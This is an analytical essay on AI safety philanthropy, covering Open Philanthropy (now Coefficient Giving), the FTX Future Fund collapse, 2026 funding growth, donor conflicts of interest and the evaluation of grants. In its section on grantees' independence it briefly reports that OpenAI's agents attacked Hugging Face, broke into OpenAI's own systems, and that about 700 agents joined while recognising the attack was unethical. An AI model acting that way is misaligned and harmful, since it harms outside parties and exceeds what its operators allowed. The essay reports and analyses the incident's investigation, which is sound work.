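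The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made much the same case as the institute, more carefully. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, but it attracted a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of the researchers he read used his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from a conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counter-arguments did not exist.

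Technical progress also contributed to the change, though less. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning produced systems whose reasoning was hard to inspect. He seems to have been right to reconsider his view of tools, since companies in 2026 sell agents that write software largely by themselves.

Most of what Karnofsky had learned before this change was about the experts. As a result, he decided to read less into a lack of expert endorsement and to give more weight to arguments that people in effective altruism took seriously. The second decision is riskier, because his opinion of that community had improved over the same years, and each change of mind made the other easier. New money did not cause the change. Elon Musk's gift to the field in 2015 made Karnofsky wonder whether the cause was still neglected.

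### The rise and fall of the FTX Future Fund

The same community soon produced a second very large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He financed the Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. According to EA Forum's *Future Fund*, it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. Nick Beckstead ran it with four colleagues, including William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. Some of the largest grants went to organisations with ties to the fund's team. Fortune (2022) reported $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview, which listed both Beckstead and MacAskill as advisers.

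The fund had made grants worth around $100 million when FTX collapsed in November. Its whole team resigned and warned, in an open letter quoted by Fortune, that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Months later, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*, some grantees had not received their money. Others had received theirs but feared that FTX's new managers would demand it back for creditors, or were unsure whether it was right to keep it. Failing to pay a promised grant can do more harm than refusing one, because the organisation may already have hired people in the expectation of receiving it.

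After the Future Fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost funding and supported some of them. Berger (2024) explains in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* why the collapse also changed Open Philanthropy's own plans. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually. Without that money, its forecast of total spending on catastrophic risks, including its own, fell by more than half. Where it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that a 1 per cent fall in a field's funding makes the next dollar about 1 per cent more useful, because the best remaining projects go unfunded. On that assumption, halving the funding doubles the value of the next dollar. Open Philanthropy therefore aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years.

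Open Philanthropy also raised the minimum standard for those grants, to avoid what Berger called the "rashness and profligacy" of some spending in the FTX era. He was thinking partly of Open Philanthropy's own record, which included helping to buy Wytham Abbey, a conference venue in Oxford, when FTX's promises made money look plentiful. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell. Berger regretted not objecting at the start, because the "effective altruist castle" had embarrassed many people who had nothing to do with it.

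The tens of billions had never existed. Open Philanthropy had lost a forecast, and it had already lowered its standards because of that forecast.

Open Philanthropy's available assets also fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped, and by March 2024 they had regained half of the loss. It paused new commitments on catastrophic risks until early 2023, but made its lasting cut in global health. Berger explained that many global health grants do a similar amount of good per dollar and are close to the minimum standard, so raising the standard slightly excludes many of them. Grants on catastrophic risks vary much more, and fewer are close to the minimum. Although nobody had found that malaria prevention worked less well than before, Open Philanthropy reduced its yearly support for GiveWell's recommended charities to $100 million, partly because GiveWell had found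 other donors.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the month that FTX collapsed, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate by date, but Berger distinguishes them in his review through the reasons he gives. Public interest had made AI risk less neglected, but few other philanthropists had started funding work on it. Governments were holding summits and setting up AI safety institutes, which gave grantees more to influence. Some of his colleagues had expected such rapid progress, so it changed their views little. Berger had not expected it, and he now thought the cause more important.

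Berger's opinion mattered more after July 2023, when he became sole chief executive after Karnofsky decided to work on AI safety full-time. Berger had joined the organisation to research global health and was a bit sceptical about AI risk, as Smith (2026) recalls in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he admitted that people who expected AGI soon had predicted recent progress much better than he had. For several years he had half expected progress to slow, and each year it had not. Because he was a sceptic who changed his mind after his predictions failed, his view is better evidence than that of someone who was already convinced, although he noted that projecting recent trends forward is also how financial bubbles grow.

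Funding was slow to follow the evidence. Open Philanthropy's yearly grants on catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the staff managing them only doubled, so it could not take advantage of the sudden interest in AI. In 2024 it committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* says this was too slow. A search for a senior expert had failed, and disappointing results from earlier grants had made the organisation slow to notice that research was becoming more productive, as better models allowed researchers to test predicted dangers on real systems. After a new team issued its $40 million call for proposals, technical grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

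### One donor narrows, and the organisation looks for others

The next change came because the main donors had limited attention. In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, announced that it would leave several small areas, worth less than 5 per cent of its yearly giving, and would stop adding new causes by default. It said its rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin". Good Ventures made the decision rather than leaving it to Open Philanthropy's staff, and said the decision was not a judgement on the value of the grantees' work.

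Moskovitz gave his reasons in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, the forum post announcing the change. He wrote that every cause took time and energy as well as money, and took more when he lacked conviction. His example was funding insect welfare when the same effort could go to chickens or pigs. He had deferred to others "for a really long time". The collapse of FTX also contributed. While Bankman-Fried was giving, Moskovitz had felt that more large donors were on the way, but afterwards he no longer did.

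The abandoned areas included a possible new programme on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could matter morally for their own sake. Neither organisation published a list of these areas, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*. In a reply to that question, someone familiar with the finances of Rethink Priorities, a research group, wrote that the decision had removed support for much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals, and probably a significant sum for digital sentience. Another funder promised to support the insect research until the end of 2026. In October 2025 Good Ventures agreed to consider digital minds after all, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, though no announced discovery about digital minds had preceded either this decision or the earlier one.

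Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk" and said the change had hastened his plans to work with others. Open Philanthropy had always intended to advise more donors once Good Ventures was giving at the rate its founders wanted. In November 2025 it became Coefficient Giving, whose *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the organisation had mostly worked as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures and that many outsiders thought the two were the same. Coefficient Giving turned its programmes into funds that any large donor could join, and a team of ten looked after the new partners.

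Donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $100 million in 2024, about 15 per cent of the total, and more than $200 million in 2025, roughly a fifth. Good Ventures still provided most of the money. The first two pooled funds that Coefficient Giving (2025) describes are for lead poisoning and economic growth, so new donors explain little of the increase in its AI grants up to that point.

### Why 2026 was so much bigger

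In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because staff had to choose between expanding existing grantees and starting new ones. By early September, Coefficient Giving was on course to nearly triple its AI giving.

| Coefficient Giving's support | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | More than $1 billion expected |
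| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | More than $150 million by early September |
| GiveWell's recommended charities | $87 million | – | $1 billion |

Coefficient Giving says its AI work is urgent because transformative AI may arrive sooner than it had thought and because a wave of new donors may follow. The last row of the table helps to weigh these reasons. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 support for global health charities from a planned $175 million to $1 billion, which it explained mainly by its growing expectation of future giving (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). This increase was even steeper than the one for AI, although short AI timelines are not needed to explain it.

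Good Ventures could also afford both. Before the year began, Coefficient Giving reported that the foundation's available assets had grown by roughly 50 per cent since the end of 2023. New evidence probably explains much of the doubling of AI grants in 2025, when staff could see safety research becoming more productive. Money, both available and expected, explains at least as much of the jump in 2026 as new evidence does.

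A funder may have reason to spend more now if other donors are about to give. Suppose an existing donor has $2 billion, and new donors will give a field nothing this year and $2 billion next year. If the existing donor gives half each year, the field receives $1 billion and then $3 billion. If the donor gives everything now, the field receives $2 billion each year, which does more good as long as each extra dollar in a year achieves less than the one before. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) makes this case and adds that organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use large sums well.

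According to the same article, the forecast multiplies three very uncertain numbers: the value of some volatile assets, the share that will go to charity soon, and the share of that which will reach the cause. If each turned out to be half what the funder expected, only an eighth of the money would arrive. Coefficient Giving thinks the total is as likely to be far larger than expected as to be low or zero. Its last forecast of this kind was about the Future Fund, which collapsed with FTX. The new forecast is better founded because there are public pledges and, since November, a market price for Anthropic's shares. If the money still fails to come, grantees that have doubled in size will have to shrink again, though they are unlikely to be asked to return what they have spent.

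The two reasons also partly conflict. If transformative AI is only two years away, there is little time to build organisations for donors who will arrive in two years, and if it is much further off, there is less need to hurry. Coefficient Giving does not know which is true, so it is funding for both possibilities.

### Faster decisions and too few grantmakers

In the spring of 2026, Coefficient Giving ran a project to find ways to speed up its grantmaking. Its staff now spend less time investigating each grant, and fewer people have to approve it. Coefficient Giving approved the first $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute 12 days after first talking to him. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. Its staff also encourage strong grantees to ask for more money, for example to buy computing power or pay higher salaries.

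At Coefficient Giving, Claire Zabel leads a team that works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject, such as policy, and hedge across different possible arrival dates. In September the organisation also launched Project Tailwind to find founders for ambitious new safety organisations, particularly among people who now work at the leading AI companies. In *Project Tailwind*, it tells them that there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

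Coefficient Giving calls staff time the main limit on its growth. Helping someone start an organisation takes far more work per dollar than renewing a grant, although the new organisation may be able to use much larger sums later. Good Ventures can quickly decide to double its giving, but few people have the experience to judge both a research plan and the person behind it, because other funders neglected the field for so long. Some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year at an AI company and think safety work there would do as much good. Open Philanthropy had nearly 150 staff at the end of 2024 and Coefficient Giving planned to add about 70 in 2026, while its AI commitments were growing sixfold.

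It also lost Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith in 2025. Their forecasts had shaped its thinking about AI, and they were among the people best placed to question its assumptions. In his letter, Berger called rebuilding an AI research team a potential priority and said it was hard to turn outside research into a funding plan.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on the timeline. Three more months of checking would use up an eighth of a two-year window, so the checks would have to make a grant about 14 per cent better to make up for the delay. Over 20 years, the same delay would use up little more than 1 per cent of the time. A funder that misjudges the timeline is therefore likely to misjudge how carefully to check its grants as well.

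Open Philanthropy's own history supports both speed and caution. Berger regretted a "painfully long delay" over lead poisoning, which the organisation began to consider in 2019 but took up in earnest only about four years later. Each decision to wait for more information had seemed reasonable by itself. Wytham Abbey shows the risk of moving too fast. A funder can sensibly move fast on a small first grant to a proven mathematician, because it can stop if the institute disappoints. A large multi-year grant needs more checking at the start, since staff and leases make it harder to reverse.

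Outsiders are now less able to check grant decisions. In its early years Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote openly about the possible drawbacks of new hires. Coefficient Giving says that this "radical transparency" did not scale well. Each of its funds now presents its own featured grants, and there is no longer a central database. Outsiders would worry less about faster decisions if they could follow the reasons for them.

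### Jobs and health return to the agenda

The expansion also brought back the economic and social effects of AI, a subject Karnofsky had ranked lower in 2016. In the summer of 2026 Coefficient Giving offered $10 million to $30 million for work on how transformative AI could affect health and prosperity, especially in poor countries. Its *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* is a call for projects on outcomes that are less than catastrophic but still sharply different from the past.

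One such outcome is that AI takes over the call-centre and software work that poorer countries sell abroad. Wages would fall, reducing the tax revenue that pays for clinics. A grantee might track incomes in those industries every quarter or help a government design taxes that depend less on wages. In a better outcome, AI speeds up drug discovery so much that clinical trials and regulators become the obstacle, and poor countries need to build up both before the drugs arrive. The call excludes projects that only use AI as a tool in health or education, which Coefficient Giving funds separately.

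Karnofsky's ranking still holds. The new money is 1 to 3 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026, and it comes from the organisation's global health side, which had mostly planned as if the future would resemble the past. The call also uses that side's usual criteria of whom a project helps, by how much, at what cost and compared with what. A funder in Humanity AI would also ask who gets to decide. Even so, the largest AI safety funder now includes call-centre workers in Manila in its plans, because its global health staff have started to take its AI forecasts seriously.

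## Does reliance on a few donors, many enriched by AI, distort the field?

A group that gets most of its money from one donor may answer to that donor and hardly anyone else. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy gave this as one reason for hesitating to supply too much of any group's budget. It also worried that its advice might distort a group's work if no other backers balanced it. By 2025 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was supplying most of the money for AI safety. Critics say that funders and grantees have conflicts of interest, that a fall in AI shares would hurt nearly all of them at once, and that the money has narrowed the field's range of ideas. The conflicts and the financial exposure are much easier to document than the effect on ideas.

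### The OpenAI grant of 2017

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI, then a non-profit, $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the grant in response. Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and press for research on alignment and future policy problems. Open Philanthropy received no shares. It expected most of the grant's benefit to come from the partnership rather than from what the money paid for.

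The argument followed from Karnofsky's 20-year forecast. If transformative AI arrived that soon, a leading laboratory would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any organisation that only studied the risks. A funder with a seat inside it could help make safety research respectable and react to events that nobody could foresee ten years ahead.

Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted this description, largely because of its technical advisers' views. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties on the page announcing the grant, and it had also consulted other laboratories and safety organisations. Readers could therefore give the judgement less weight, but people with a stake in it had still helped to form it.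 Five months later Open Philanthropy stopped disclosing such relationships publicly.

Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the money from Open Philanthropy's grant could hardly matter to a laboratory with such rich backers, and that what OpenAI gained was an endorsement. He called the exchange "mutual validation". By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy would not have disputed that the grant conferred legitimacy, since it hoped to gain some for safety research. But the legitimacy went to the whole company, which worked mostly on making AI more capable.

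Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, but it is much less clear that having a seat on OpenAI's board made any difference. Participants in a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, disagreed about how much OpenAI had given up by offering the seat, and one pointed out that a single director's influence is hard to establish in any company. Later events suggest that one seat gave little power to restrain OpenAI, since even a majority of the board could not enforce its decision to remove the chief executive. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left the board, the directors dismissed Sam Altman. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and how most of the directors who had removed him left.

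The personal ties then shifted from OpenAI to a rival, Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues left OpenAI to found in 2021. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Dustin Moskovitz, the field's largest donor, was an early investor in Anthropic, so he had a financial interest in one of the companies his grantees study. The OpenAI grant had involved no such interest.

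Pollard reports a spokesperson's statement that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit they have not named in 2025, to avoid profiting personally. This is a good answer to suspicions of greed, but the non-profit still gains when Anthropic does, and outsiders cannot check whether its money will go to groups that assess the company. Alexander Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less of a personal stake than others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

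Safety donors and AI companies had ties before any of these organisations existed. Campos and Schiff describe how Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the institute's main donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. For years, the people who feared AI were often the same people who wanted to build it, because both fearing it and building it required taking it seriously before others did.

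### Can grantees judge the companies?

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in three outside investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Cotra had worked for Coefficient Giving until 2025. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, a laboratory that Coefficient Giving helped to start and still funds. METR's edition of their report (2026) describes him as contracting with METR for the work.

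Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms under which its three investigators worked. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, but the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important. They reported that it had not, except where noted. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on a draft.

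The investigators reached a damaging conclusion, that about 700 agents had joined the attack and had recognised that it was unethical. Their analysis ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's own account to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Their need for access threatened their independence more than their funding did. A company that dislikes one report can decline to invite the same people again, whether a donor, a government or a bank pays their salaries. A legal right to inspect would reduce this threat in a way that changing donors would not.

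The inquiry was also a weak test of the donors' influence, because a stake in Anthropic should, if anything, make people harsher towards OpenAI, its main competitor. An equally critical investigation of Anthropic by a group that hopes for money from Anthropic's staff would be better evidence of independence.

The prospect of so much wealth has not silenced everyone in the safety field, and there is plenty of criticism of Anthropic from within it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety standards, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it listed its shares, among them Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September over safety.

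But people who withhold criticism of donors leave no evidence of it. In a comment on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a member of the effective altruism community recalled not wanting to insult Sam Bankman-Fried even after FTX collapsed, in case he regained his influence. The commenter's friends outside the movement thought its members had an incentive to flatter anyone about to become rich. This is one person's recollection, but it is believable because a donor doesn't have to ask for anything, or even know that someone has softened a criticism.

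The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest than Coefficient Giving. Most of its directors also sit on the board of the company it is supposed to hold to its mission (Inside Philanthropy, 2026). If the foundation paid a laboratory to test OpenAI's models, the laboratory would be reporting on a company that most of its funder's directors help to run. The findings could still be honest, but readers would be sensible to look for independent confirmation.

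### What if AI shares fell?

Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimated that the stock market listings planned by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors gave away 10 per cent of that each year, they would give $37 billion. In September 2026 Berger rounded this up, saying that AI wealth might soon add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Because his figure is based on Ransohoff's, it does not independently confirm hers.

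Both the payout rate and the value of the assets are uncertain. US law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5 per cent a year, which would be $18.5 billion on the same assets. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. Most of the $370 billion is in shares of two companies, so the total depends on their share prices.

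Anthropic's first weeks on the market show how much that matters. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing price of $83 a share and about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day. Five days after the listing, the shares fell below $83 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). On 4 December they closed at $91.88, up almost 11 per cent in a day (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*).

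Anthropic's founders have made a revocable promise to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and the value of that pledge depends on the share price. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, counts about 1.69 billion founders' shares. The pledge therefore covers roughly 1.35 billion shares, and each $1 rise in the share price adds about $1.35 billion to its value. The rise on 4 December alone added about $12 billion, more than twenty times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and 2025 together.

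A fall in AI share prices would have the opposite effect. The forum post *AI stocks could crash* explains why it might hit safety donors especially hard. Good Ventures still appeared to hold Meta shares, and other donors had stakes in Anthropic. AI shares would also probably fall together with other speculative investments, so donors' capital might halve. Something similar happened in 2022, when Meta's share price dropped and Open Philanthropy paused new commitments on catastrophic risks.

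When a donor's shares fall in value, its funding for new grants can fall by a larger percentage because it has already promised money to existing ones. Suppose a donor owns $10 billion in shares and gives away a tenth of their value each year. Of the first $1 billion, $600 million goes to multi-year grants it has already promised and $400 million to new ones. If the shares lose 40 per cent of their value, the yearly budget drops to $600 million, leaving nothing for new grants. If they lose half, the donor has to break promises or sell more shares at a low price.

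Some donors deliberately keep AI shares, a practice called mission hedging. If AI advances faster than expected, the danger grows, but so does the money available to address it. If AI advances more slowly, donors have less to give, but there is also less danger to address. This argument is reasonable if share prices and danger rise and fall together, but they may not. Higher interest rates or a surplus of data centres could halve the value of AI companies without making AI any safer. A serious accident could be worse, because it might wipe out donors' wealth just when safety researchers needed emergency funding.

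Attracting more donors does not solve this if they all own the same shares. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder, and he expects medium-sized donors to matter more. Having ten Anthropic employees with different opinions as donors would protect a charity if one of them changed their mind, but would do little to protect it if Anthropic had a bad year.

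The obvious remedy is for donors to sell some of their shares and diversify. *Most donors get risk wrong*, a forum post by a donation adviser, criticises donors who hold the money they plan to give in a single company's stock but then fund only the safest charities. It argues that they should take less risk with their investments and more with their grants. Most Anthropic employees cannot sell much before the spring of 2027, and anyone who sells will miss any later gains. But selling would also reduce the conflict of interest, since a donor without shares has no financial reason to protect the company. Stan warns that otherwise independent scrutiny of frontier AI will increasingly depend on the valuations of frontier AI companies.

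### Has the money narrowed the field's ideas?

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Applicants can learn what such a small group likes and write their proposals to match. Campos and Schiff report a criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". They trace much of the field's vocabulary to two small institutes where few members had a background in technical AI research.

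Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community" whose members share moral convictions and produce knowledge largely for one another. They say its forums, career advice, forecasts and prize contests hold it together. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a harsher, ideological criticism, arguing that the ambition to build AGI comes from a bundle of movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, with roots in twentieth-century eugenics.

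Neither argument measures the effect of funding. Campos and Schiff's history suggests that some of the influence went from the field to its donors. The institutes and the online community around them mostly developed their distinctive ideas between 2005 and the early 2010s, with modest support from a few private donors, and the large donations came only from 2015 onwards. Donors seem to have chosen a culture that already existed and then helped it to grow. The origin of an idea also doesn't settle whether it is true. An engineered virus, for example, would be just as dangerous if the first person to warn about it had objectionable views.

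Research on AI ethics has a similar problem, because much of the money comes from technology companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare these companies with the tobacco industry, which paid for academic research and damaged its quality. They ask readers to imagine a health conference whose speakers and organisers all took tobacco money. The comparison is a good reason for concern, but its evidence of harm comes from research funded by the tobacco industry.

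*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites Young and colleagues' criticism that corporate influence at the FAccT conference had led to conflicts of interest in peer review, which fits with Rodrigo Ochigame's account of the Media Lab. It also cites a 2005 study in which academics with industry funding published more than others, though this correlation may arise because companies choose productive researchers.

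The most detailed numbers concern the gap between safety and ethics research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 609 of the 6,442 (9.5 per cent) contained keywords from both fields. Among authors with more than one paper, 83.1 per cent of co-authorships were within one field.

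They also found that a chain of up to five co-authorships connected the safety author to the ethics author in 16.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random. The gap between the fields is therefore real, but smaller than the first figure suggests. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had used keywords from both fields across their papers.

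Roytburg and Miller also stress that the safety and ethics camps depend on a few go-betweens, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest co-authorship paths between the two. The figure was still 52.9 per cent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of this dependence is a feature of co-authorship in general rather than a result of the dispute between the camps.

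They list separate "funding streams" among the things that divide the camps, but they collected no data on who paid for the research. Different university departments, methods and conferences could produce the same pattern. None of these studies makes the comparison needed to measure an effect of funding. That would involve comparing similar researchers with and without it, such as applicants who narrowly won a grant and applicants who narrowly missed one, to see whether their subjects or conclusions came to differ.

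Research on invertebrates, and probably on digital minds, lost support when Good Ventures narrowed its giving in 2024. This is a better sign of donors' influence because it shows that a donor's limited attention can decide which questions researchers are paid to study, though it doesn't show whether money changes their conclusions.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics in AI ethics believe that donors' interest in human extinction draws attention, talent and money away from harms that people already suffer. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States. Each participant read either nothing or five news items on one topic (AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits), then rated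 what AI might do.

The items about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment did not replicate this result. People thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than the catastrophic ones, regardless of what they had read.

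This is good evidence that people who read about one danger can still worry about another. But the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, not the effect of years of coverage. They also cannot tell us much about institutions, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Unlike worry, a foundation's budget and a senator's time for hearings are fixed, so giving more to one danger can leave less for another.

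In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) challenge, step by step, the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One version holds that such talk creates hype, which attracts investment and so diverts attention from those harms. They answer that ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the fear, and that more investment would not necessarily make people neglect present harms. To critics who suspect companies of using distant dangers as a diversion, they reply that the companies also worry openly about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

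There is little sign that donations to AI safety directly reduce funding for AI ethics. Open Philanthropy weighed AI safety against causes such as global health and immigration policy, rather than against audits of hiring software. Ford and MacArthur pay for AI ethics out of programmes on rights, labour and democracy that safety donors never financed. If Moskovitz had ignored AI, his money would probably have gone to fighting malaria or improving farm animal welfare. The two sides compete more directly for journalists' time, good researchers and space in legislation. Critics of the funded fellows in Congress were worried about this competition, and experiments on newspaper readers cannot settle whether they were right.

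### Paying for dissent

Funders respond to the charge of narrowness by saying that they fund people who disagree with them. Berger and Oehlsen write that Open Philanthropy's early grantees disagreed about both the dangers of AI and the remedies, and that Open Philanthropy saw this disagreement as an advantage. Their main example is a pair of papers on AI and biological weapons. One was alarming, and the other, from RAND, was reassuring. Open Philanthropy had funded both groups.

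The example carries some weight because a funder that feared engineered pathogens gave money to an institute that then published a reassuring result, and the funder later cited that result in public. But a grant to an institute does not necessarily pay for a particular paper. The RAND finding also covered only the models of the time, so a funder worried about later models could accept it without changing any plans.

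In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI risk. According to Berger and Oehlsen, the top prize went to a paper that "strongly challenged our thinking at the time". Few foundations offer money for arguments that their largest bets may be mistaken, and a prize is a cheap way to find arguments that friends and advisers have missed. However, the award does not show that the paper changed Open Philanthropy's views. Open Philanthropy chose the question and awarded the prizes, and its spending on AI safety grew severalfold in the following years.

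Both examples are disagreements about how likely a danger is or how soon it may come. A funder that decides by estimating risks can use an answer whether it raises or lowers the estimate. It can do much less with the objection that a few donors should not set priorities for a technology that affects everyone, which neither the contest nor the biology papers addressed.

People who hold that view mostly get their money elsewhere. Humanity AI supports AI Now and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. The variety of ideas therefore depends more on having several funders with different aims than on any one funder's tolerance. Berger told an audience in July that he did not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the coming wave of donations. Whether he is right will depend largely on Anthropic's employees, who could spread their money widely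 but may find it easier to give it to an organisation that already has the staff to distribute it.

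## How well has the grantmaking worked?

Most of the published evidence on whether AI grants have worked comes from grantmakers or their grantees. It shows that the field has grown and that companies and governments use some of the research donors funded, but not how much AI risk has fallen, if at all.

### Why success is hard to recognise

Most safety grants aim to prevent something from happening, so their success is hard to observe. Suppose ten years of grants cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9, which would be an excellent return on a few billion dollars. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise only from 90 per cent to 91, so avoiding one would be very weak evidence that the grants had worked. A catastrophe would not prove that the grants were bad either.

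Grants also take a long time to show benefits. Open Philanthropy wrote in March 2025, ten years after its launch, that its early grants were now old enough to show material signs of impact.

Another difficulty is estimating a grant's counterfactual impact, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. For example, a hypothetical $10 million grant trains 100 researchers. If there was a 30 per cent chance that another donor would have paid for all of it, the funder can claim credit for only 70 researchers, and the effective cost of each rises from $100,000 to about $143,000.

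Even that is too simple, because the other donor still has its $10 million. If it would have spent the money on something half as useful, the grant also deserves credit for another 15 researchers' worth of good (30 per cent of 50), which brings the total to 85. Both the 30 per cent and the "half as useful" are guesses about events that never took place.

Several funders can also truthfully claim the same success. If three donors each give $4 million to an institute that needs all $12 million to open, each can say that it would not exist without them. Adding up the successes in their annual reports would count the institute three times. If the other donors would have covered any one donor's missing share, no single donor's gift determined whether the institute opened, even though the three gifts together funded it.

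Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that many grantees want only a minority of their budget from any one source, so a dollar from a new donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. Coefficient Giving estimates that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. This estimate warrants some caution because it appeared in an appeal for donors.

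A funder has the best claim to credit when it starts a project itself, by writing the plan and persuading someone to lead it. Hazell calls this active grantmaking, and there seems to be plenty of room for it. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that after ten years of grants, perhaps most of the useful things to do about transformative AI still have no significant project behind them. This is meant as an invitation to founders, but it is also a fairly sobering assessment of the grantmaking so far.

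### What Open Philanthropy said about itself

Open Philanthropy reviewed its own work every year, and the early reviews claimed little success for its AI work. *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* (reposted by Gertler, 2020) found "hints of impact" in criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, where its grants were oldest and aimed at quick results. Staff had finished one major case study of a possible success and were working on several shorter ones. They kept the case studies private because these drew on frank conversations with grantees. Grantees probably speak more freely that way, but outsiders can't check the conclusions.

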